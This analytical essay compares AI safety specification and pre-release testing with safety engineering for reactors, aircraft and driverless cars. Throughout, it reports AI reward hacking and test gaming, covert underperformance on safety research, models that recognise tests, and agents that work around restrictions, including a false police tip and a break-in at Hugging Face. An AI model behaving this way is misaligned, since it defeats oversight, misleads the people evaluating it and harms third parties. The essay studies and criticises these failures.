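A maximum drug dose is an easy safety requirement to state. The "never" half of the rule for nuclear weapons, that they must not detonate without the right signals, is almost as short. The requirements for a reactor are slightly longer. Even in an accident, the IAEA's standards require a plant to control the chain reaction, cool the fuel and confine the radioactive material. Regulators then set numerical limits. US rules, for example, require emergency cooling to keep the fuel cladding below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) if a coolant pipe breaks, and engineers can check a design against that figure.

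Nobody has written a comparable sentence for a general AI assistant, which has to act well on requests its developers never thought of. Even familiar requests can be hard, because the best answer can depend on who is asking. Someone who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous may be a worried parent, a nurse or a person considering suicide. The rule "Respond well to each of them" covers all three cases, but two inspectors could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the assistant had complied.

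### From hazards to a finished machine

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers of critical systems get from a general wish for safety to a machine that a regulator can approve. Their process has eight steps, simplified here for an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how they fail.
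2. State what the autopilot has to achieve, such as holding a given altitude.
3. Look for hazards, meaning circumstances in which it could cause harm. An unexpected dive is one.
4. Write safety requirements that limit those hazards, for instance that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safeguards introduce. A fire-suppression system, for example, can itself fail.
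6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
7. Build it, and verify that the design and the product meet the safety requirements.
8. Set out the whole argument and its evidence for whoever has to approve the aircraft.

Engineers repeat the earlier steps whenever a later one reveals a new hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby think this chain breaks in two places for AI. Steps 6 and 7 depend on understanding how the machine works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible when it has learned its behaviour. Developers rely instead on random testing and red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour), which give very low confidence. Steps 1 to 5 are a problem mainly for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build into their own products. The developer doesn't know whether the model will be used in a law office or a chemical plant, so can't describe its environment or search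 it for hazards.

Only the trouble with steps 6 and 7 comes from learning. A spreadsheet program doesn't learn, but its maker still can't list the hazards of everything its customers will calculate.

### When a measure becomes a target

Developers who can't state exactly what they want can still measure something close to it, such as whether users liked an answer or whether code passed its tests. The danger of relying on such a proxy is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

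In its mildest form the law is a matter of luck. Suppose a company has many candidate programs and keeps the one with the highest test score. The programs' true quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The score equals true quality plus random noise, which is independent of quality, averages zero and has the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives

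expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)],

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two variances are equal here, so the fraction is one half. The best of 1,000 candidates will typically score about 96, an apparent gain of 46 points, but its expected quality is only about 73. Half of the apparent gain was luck.

The company has still done well, and would do better with more candidates, but this depends on the kind of noise. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 999 programs in 1,000, and the remaining one exploits a bug in the test to get a higher score than is possible without it. Programs that exploit the bug are of average quality.

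| Number of candidates | Expected quality of the winner, ordinary noise | Expected quality of the winner, rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 65 |
| 100 | 68 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 77 | 50 |

The test with the bug is the better of the two for up to 100 candidates. With 10,000, a program that exploits the bug almost certainly wins, and the company might as well have picked a program at random.

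El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version of this. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true quality, higher scores correlate with lower quality among the top scorers. By their rule of thumb for such cases, a proxy needs a correlation of about 0.99995 with the goal before it is safe to select the top 1 per cent. The risk is much smaller with normal distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that in that case pursuing the proxy continues to improve the true goal even if the errors are correlated with it, as long as the errors vary less than the goal.

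Real AI training can go beyond the mild case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used one AI model's ratings as the true value, and the ratings of a second model, trained to imitate the first, as the proxy. As the researchers optimised harder for the proxy, the true value rose and then fell, which can't happen under the formula above.

Adaptation may make large errors more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program whose recommendations gradually change what its user likes, and find that harmful over-optimisation can appear even in this simple setting. A test on a fixed set of past data would miss the effect, because the recorded user does not respond to the program's recommendations. The simulation shows only that this can happen, but real recommendation programs also have users whose tastes change.

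### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also measure some of the things people want accurately and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of an online platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers' overall satisfaction is the sum of these four values. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the values' squares at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the program's objective, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

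Suppose the platform's revenue and engagement start at 1 and its other two values at 7, for a total of 16, and no value can fall below zero. As the program shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four values are 5. The program continues past that point because its own measure is still improving, and it stops only when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two values are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

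Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also assume that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimising any fixed objective that omits something eventually brings overall satisfaction below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the platform example, the floor at zero limits the loss.

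The theorem applies to any optimiser, whether or not it learns, that pursues an unchanging objective without stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid its result. One is to keep the omitted attributes constant, though that is hard when the set of them is large and unknown. The other is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the revisions. Relying on revisions also means that the specification is never finished, whereas a nuclear regulator expects to see the requirements before the machine runs.

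Designers may be unable to write down everything needed to get an objective right the first time. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable agent judged only by outcomes. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not do this. Designers who thought of this trick could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list.

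They prove that, under certain conditions, the designer has to supply at least

D / a bits of information,

where a is the agent's chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, at best, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For the grid agent they suggest a total of millions or billions of terabytes. But the answer depends heavily on D. Suppose that 1 is the best possible score, that anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, that pursuing an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, and that a is one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel.

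The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, except within groups of outcomes that are all equally good. Human values are more regular than that. An engineer who knows not to black out one city does not need to be told not to black out the next. I therefore think the result is a good explanation of why patching an objective one failure at a time may never end, but not a realistic estimate of how much an AI would have to learn.

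### Reward hacking in practice

Coding agents provide the best measurements of reward hacking, because their work comes with an obvious proxy, the test suite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test asked for both in one query.

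Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the share of hidden tests they passed was at most 21 percentage points lower than the share of visible ones. On tasks above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent was supposed to build a compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run. It instead wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the test inputs and returned memorised answers.

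Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program whose features work separately but not together may simply be a bad program, and the weaker models did have larger gaps. The result is better evidence that, on large tasks, a perfect score on visible tests is a poor proxy for whether the software works.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes more clear-cut cheating by o3, an OpenAI model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Where it found cheating, it checked every run on the same tasks and found many more attempts. The first check had missed many of these because they had failed and so had not produced high scores.

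METR also tried asking for honest work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by the institute Yudkowsky founded, reproduces the results. The cheating rate was 80 per cent with the original instructions and stayed at 80 when METR added "Please do not cheat". Asking for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended raised it to 95 per cent, and appealing to the work's value for Alzheimer's research lowered it only to 70.

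These figures are from 2025, but the problem persists in newer models. According to Rogero, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested the same way. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether more capable models cheat more. Most of these failures began with one agent and one flawed test, before any spread between agents of the kind Vaid measured.

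### Fixed machines with the wrong requirements

Bad specifications are a problem outside AI too. Leveson found that most accidents involving software came from flawed requirements rather than programming errors. The overheating of the chemical reactor in England was one such accident.

The Boeing 737 MAX, a more recent case, had larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control, and 346 people died. The software had worked as designed, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within seconds, so its safety analysis did not treat one faulty sensor as a potential catastrophe.

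Bloomfield and Rushby regard the crashes as an egregious example of a typical failure, in which the requirements did not address a hazard. They say the trouble arises at step 5, the check that the requirements are right, and that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from step 7, the check that the system meets them.

An airliner has a fixed design, a clear purpose and a trained crew. If its makers can still get the requirements wrong, adaptation can't be the main reason specifications fail. Open-ended use is a better explanation. A thermostat that learns a household's habits is adaptive, but it is simple to specify because it only has to keep the room between, say, 18 and 22 degrees. A chatbot with frozen weights is much harder to specify, because people bring it all sorts of problems.

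I think this objection is largely right, but it leaves out that adaptation can make a gap in the specification more likely to cause harm. The gap in the MCAS requirements did no harm until a sensor happened to fail. Training an AI system, by contrast, searches a vast number of behaviours for those that score well, and is likely to find a gap that offers an easy way to a high score. In the table above, the same rare bug was nearly harmless among 10 candidates but ruinous among 10,000.

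This can happen even if the finished system never changes. Rogero cites a program that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from. Its designers had not asked for this, but their measure of success rewarded it because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The program performed much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

### Narrowing the job

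If open-ended use is the main difficulty, one remedy is to specify the whole system in which a model works and limit what that system is for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of an AI model. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email from a bank has no information about whether the bank or a thief will send it, and the text may be identical in both cases. The harm comes from the link or attachment that somebody adds later. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming mail.

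Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation authority certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings rather than in its code.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for misuse, where a person supplies the harmful purpose, than for agents that cause trouble without being told to. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the test. Better barriers around the models might have prevented this, so safety still depended on the whole system. But a model less inclined to cheat would also have been safer in the same surroundings.

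Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed in 2023 that developers borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. For a car, the domain is the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. For an AI system, it would be the users, tasks and conditions the system is meant for. Khlaaf argues that without such limits nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses and each brings its own risks.

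A defined domain makes the first five steps of the engineering chain possible again. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example limits its dosing software to adult inpatients and a list of 200 drugs. Analysts can then find out who uses the software, what information it receives and how a wrong dose would reach a patient. The device that blocks excessive doses is what Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, which checks the main system while it runs. Guards work well where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Similarly, a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow are enough to trigger a reactor shutdown without a detailed model of the core.

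Narrow limits make a system less general. A company that sells an assistant for almost any task can't confine it to 200 drugs without selling a different product. People also use systems in ways their makers did not intend, so stating a limit without enforcing it offers little protection. Narrow limits make most sense where mistakes are dangerous and the task is well defined. They do little for the safety of the general assistants that hundreds of millions of people use.

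### Filling the gaps with judgement

People rarely give one another complete instructions either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's objective with a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties presumably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Nobody can foresee every such case, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Courts also can't verify some conditions, much as designers can't turn some goals into a workable reward. They conclude that mistakes in an AI's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

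People trade anyway, because law and custom supply the terms that contracts leave out. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research into building AI that could fill the gaps in its instructions in the same way. Today's language models have learned from enormous amounts of text about what people expect of each other, so a model buying peas would hardly need to be told to refuse rotten ones.

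The best reply to pessimism about specification is that learning can be an advantage, because a learned system may infer what rule-writers would have wanted in cases their rules don't cover. The SpecBench results offer some support for this. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their performance on visible and hidden tests, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to a better understanding of the specification's intent.

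But a model can understand an intention without acting on it, so better inference won't by itself make the model do what people want. Rogero reports that models sometimes refer to an instruction not to cheat in their written reasoning and then cheat anyway. OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research tested what o3 would do when people's instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. The model strongly favoured the grading program, and increasingly so as training went on.

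OpenAI now relies more openly on judgement. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI gives as a reason that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

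OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a good case for explicit rules. With a clear public target, people can tell whether a surprising behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", nobody outside the model could debate where the limits should lie. In one of the post's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first is a violation. Any reader can check a model's answer against that. If the only guidance were to show care for those affected, one reviewer might expect a warning about smoking and another might find it preachy.

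The October revision probably reduces checkability less than its emphasis on values suggests. The firm safety boundaries remain, and most of what OpenAI removed concerned style, where errors seldom do much harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Safe behaviour is harder to specify in the cases between firm prohibitions and matters of taste, where the model has to weigh one value against another. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the statements in its Model Spec as possible. A tester can usually tell whether a model followed a rule such as "don't help anyone make a bomb", but somebody has to judge whether an answer shows care, and that judgement is itself a proxy. If developers train a model on the judge's ratings, Goodhart's law applies, and the model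 can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots just as it can exploit a bug in a test.

Worked examples could make the judging more consistent, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so give no guidance on hard cases. OpenAI could publish harder examples with the answers it wants. It could also give the Spec to independent reviewers and measure how often they agree on cases the document does not mention.

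## What testing before release can establish

Once a developer has decided what counts as a failure, it can run the system many times and count the failures. Finding none does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

When np is 3, this chance is about 5 per cent. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run would therefore happen less than one time in twenty, and statisticians use

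p ≤ 3/n

as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

A thousand trials without a failure support a claim of at most three failures in a thousand, and a claim of one in a million takes three million trials. Calculating this bound requires no knowledge of how the system works, so it is the same for a parachute and a neural network. Some nuclear equipment can be tested enough to support the reliability it needs. According to Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, the primary protection system of Britain's Sizewell reactor must fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is called on. About 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would support that claim.

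Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the same difficulty as a prediction. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is one in two, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Claiming much more than this requires strong grounds for confidence from outside the test, which nuclear weapons engineers get from physics.

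### A million years of flying

Aircraft controls have to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, consider a flight-control system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement will run, on average, for

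10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours

before it fails, or about 1.14 million years. If the testers run 10,000 units at once, they can expect the first failure after 114 years. To reach 95 per cent confidence by the 3/n rule, they would need three times as much running, with no failures at all.

Repairing each bug and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the frequent bugs first, and each remaining one takes longer to show itself. Littlewood and Strigini mention a study of large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years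 of running. (Littlewood's 2005 talk puts the share above 60 per cent.)

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, run them together, and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if the teams made some of the same mistakes, the two might fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would still have a better than nine-in-ten chance of showing no joint failure, so the testers could conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's safety by a factor of a thousand.

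These difficulties arise even in systems that do not adapt. Butler and Finelli assume a fixed program with a constant chance of failure per input. They add that if the chance changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. Testing an adaptive system would therefore take longer than the million years needed for a static one.

Airlines have flown such software anyway. Littlewood cites an estimate from accident records of about one dangerous failure per ten million hours for each aircraft system. The software turned out to be very safe, although nobody could have shown this by testing it beforehand.

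### When trials are cheap

The same NASA paper also contains a calculation that is much more favourable to testing. A flight-control system reads its sensors about ten times a second, so it has to get 360,000 inputs right on every 10-hour flight. A system that receives fewer inputs has fewer chances to fail, and if testers can run through its inputs faster than real time, they need far less of it. Butler and Finelli keep the requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour periods and assume that each test takes a tenth of a second:

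| Inputs in normal use | Expected testing time before one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |

The last row amounts to about 417 million tests. The paper sets this result aside because aircraft controls can't be slowed down. It also warns that slow systems usually need more time per input, and that somebody has to check each answer.

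A frozen AI model is closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. Its developer can run 1,000 identical copies at once, which would cut 1.32 years of testing to about 12 hours. Testing also leaves the model intact, whereas testing a weapon part often destroys it. AI is easier to test than a bomb in this respect, but the advantage shrinks for agents, which can take hours to complete a single task.

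Widely used models also have many more chances to fail. Suppose an assistant answers a billion requests a day. A million tests without a harmful answer would still be compatible with up to 3,000 harmful answers every day. To lower that limit to three a day, the developer would need a billion clean tests. Computers could produce the answers, but if people had to read them at one a minute, it would take more than 9,000 working years.

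Littlewood and Strigini (2011) came to a similar view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts had shifted from the number of trials to the test set-up and the method for deciding which answers are correct.

### Representative inputs and a reliable judge

The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of inputs used in the test. Suppose one real request in 100,000 is of a kind the testers left out, and the model fails on half of these. Its true failure rate is then at least five in a million, however many tests it passed. Fixed software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini observe that operating systems are much more reliable at some sites than at others, and nobody knows how to use a result from one site to predict reliability at another.

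People who want a model to misbehave can make rare failures common, because they search for inputs that cause failures and share what they find. A failure that affects one random request in a billion could affect every request from someone who knows the right wording. Testers can hire people to attack the model in the same way, but those attacks are not a random sample of the ones it will face after release. The rule that n random trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, therefore doesn't limit how often a more inventive attacker will succeed.

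The judge matters just as much. If it notices only a fraction d of the failures, a clean run limits the failures it would have noticed, and the bound on all failures becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × d).

If a judge catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the test gives no bound on that kind. In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, the visible tests accepted every successful cheat, so repeating them would not have revealed any cheating.

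A stricter judge may catch more bad answers but raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, a million tests will produce about 1,000 false alarms, a manageable number for people to check. A billion tests would produce about a million.

Testers can judge an autopilot in simulation by simply comparing the altitude the pilot chose with the altitude the aircraft held. An assistant that gives medical or legal advice needs a judge that knows a good deal about the subject, and that judge may make mistakes similar to the assistant's, especially if both are language models trained on similar text.

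### Forecasting rare failures

A test can estimate the probability of a harmful answer as well as record a pass or a fail. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities to estimate the risk across many more queries than were tested. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability of a specified bad answer, either from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words or by asking many times. They then measure how the highest probability grows as they add queries, and extend that trend to larger numbers of queries.

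Here is an invented example. Among 100 queries, the most dangerous one has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the bad answer. Among 1,000, the most dangerous has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it will shrink by about the same proportion with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
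|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers found that such forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. Conventional software offers no comparable warning, because it either fails on a given input or doesn't, and a near miss on one input usually doesn't help predict failure on another. In this respect, a trained model can be easier to test than ordinary code.

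The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on later queries resembling the test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and repeating the forecast while the model is in service. It leaves uncertainty ranges for the forecasts to later work. The tester also has to specify the bad behaviour first, so the method can't forecast kinds of behaviour that nobody has thought of.

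### Self-driving cars

Driverless taxis have tested the statistical argument in practice. They rely on learned software, share the road with people who react to them, and cause harm that is easy to count.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, matching that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes

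3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years, according to Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release, and Kalra added that widespread use would be "the true test".

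Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has almost reached the 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million of the earlier miles, up to the end of 2024. Both analyses leave out freeways.

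| Study and type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo: any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues: serious enough to report to police | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues: nonfatal injury | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68–89% |

The intervals in the top two rows treat the human crash rate as exact and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. They don't cover the harder problem of making the comparison fair. People fail to report many of their crashes, so Waymo corrects for this with a national estimate. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each crash and made a subjective judgment about whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody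 inside, so fewer people could be hurt.

These problems are unlikely to account for reductions this large, and two quite different methods both show reductions. Estimates for less common types of crash are less certain. Teoh and colleagues count only three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above that of human drivers, with an interval from 62 per cent below to 269 per cent above. Waymo, with over five times the mileage, reports 86 per cent fewer cyclist injury crashes than expected. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a separate analysis covering 56.7 million miles, found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87 to 99 per cent.

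Deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. That is too few to detect anything but a very large difference between Waymo and human drivers, and Waymo says it does not yet have the mileage for a statistically significant result. Its figures also combine all of its software releases, so they cover a series of different systems, with the most recent contributing the most miles.

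Waymo's record thus shows that a learned system in adaptive surroundings has become safer than the people it replaces, at least on ordinary city streets. But Kalra and Paddock were right that the proof would come from use. Waymo could collect that proof because a crash harms a few people at most and leaves everyone else able to respond. In 2023, a car from its competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month, and cities could learn from the accident. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity gets only one try with superintelligence, its developers will not be able to collect such a record.

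### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts from many countries, warns that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

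Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of its tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1 per cent provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so a million clean tests count as only 10,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from three in a million to three in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Testers usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

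A model may also underperform because of a task's purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they described it as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

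If a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, its developer may conclude that it lacks the ability, even though it would have done much better had the task been described differently. Results from an older model are little help in predicting this gap. OpenAI found essentially no gap in GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the newer model it grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

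The study also demonstrates a way to look for the problem, which is to give a model the same task under several descriptions and compare the scores. If the scores differ, a single test would have misled the testers, though matching scores rule out only the descriptions they tried. Testers can also make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real user requests, but this works less well for rare and dangerous situations, which few users have been in.

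Fixed machines can also behave differently under test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly while it lasted. Researchers exposed the behaviour by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Training can produce this kind of behaviour in a model without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code for an investigator to find.

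### Tests with real consequences

To learn how an agent behaves in realistic conditions, a developer may have to let it use real websites and tools. The agent can then do damage before anyone has approved it for release.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday work inside the company, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. But the incident took about two months to detect and report, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic suspended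 live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Dangerous tests predate AI agents. The explosion at Chernobyl happened during a safety test, and fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached hundreds of people. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was developing struck and killed a pedestrian. Testing an AI agent is different because a laboratory can't always tell in advance how far the test will extend. Fermi's team knew that the chain reaction would stay in the pile, but an agent with an internet connection can contact any website that accepts its messages.

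Cutting the internet connection during a test keeps the agent from affecting outside systems but makes the test less realistic. A simulated website may lack the detail that would have led the agent to do something unexpected, and the agent may detect that it is being tested. Developers can partly solve these problems by replaying recorded web pages or by giving the agent access to a few real services whose owners have agreed to take part. For the most capable agents, a less realistic test is probably better, because a realistic one could cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

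### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think of. Some researchers argue that such a proof is impossible in principle for advanced AI.

Their argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Henry Rice later generalised the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that, for any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

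In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, published in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm. Suppose somebody has a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people. Anyone could then use it to solve Turing's problem:

1. Take any program P and any input.
2. Write a new program that runs P on that input in a harmless simulation and, if P ever stops, does something harmful.
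3. Ask the checker whether the new program is harmful.

Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program would do harm. For any program P, someone could write a new program that simulates P harmlessly and does harm only if P stops. Checking the new program would then reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so a perfect harm checker is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because a superintelligence could run any program.

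The theorem is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but an engineer needs an answer for only one program and can choose which program to build. For example, the hospital device that blocks excessive drug doses might follow this rule: if the requested dose is above the maximum, deliver nothing; otherwise deliver the requested dose. Whatever the request, the delivered dose is never above the maximum. This short proof holds even if the request comes from an AI that is trying to poison the patient, because it doesn't depend on where the request came from.

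A checker can also be useful without being perfect. It can approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, much as building inspectors refuse a design that nobody can analyse, even though it might be sound. Rice's theorem guarantees that such a checker will sometimes reject a safe program, but the theorem allows every approval to be correct.

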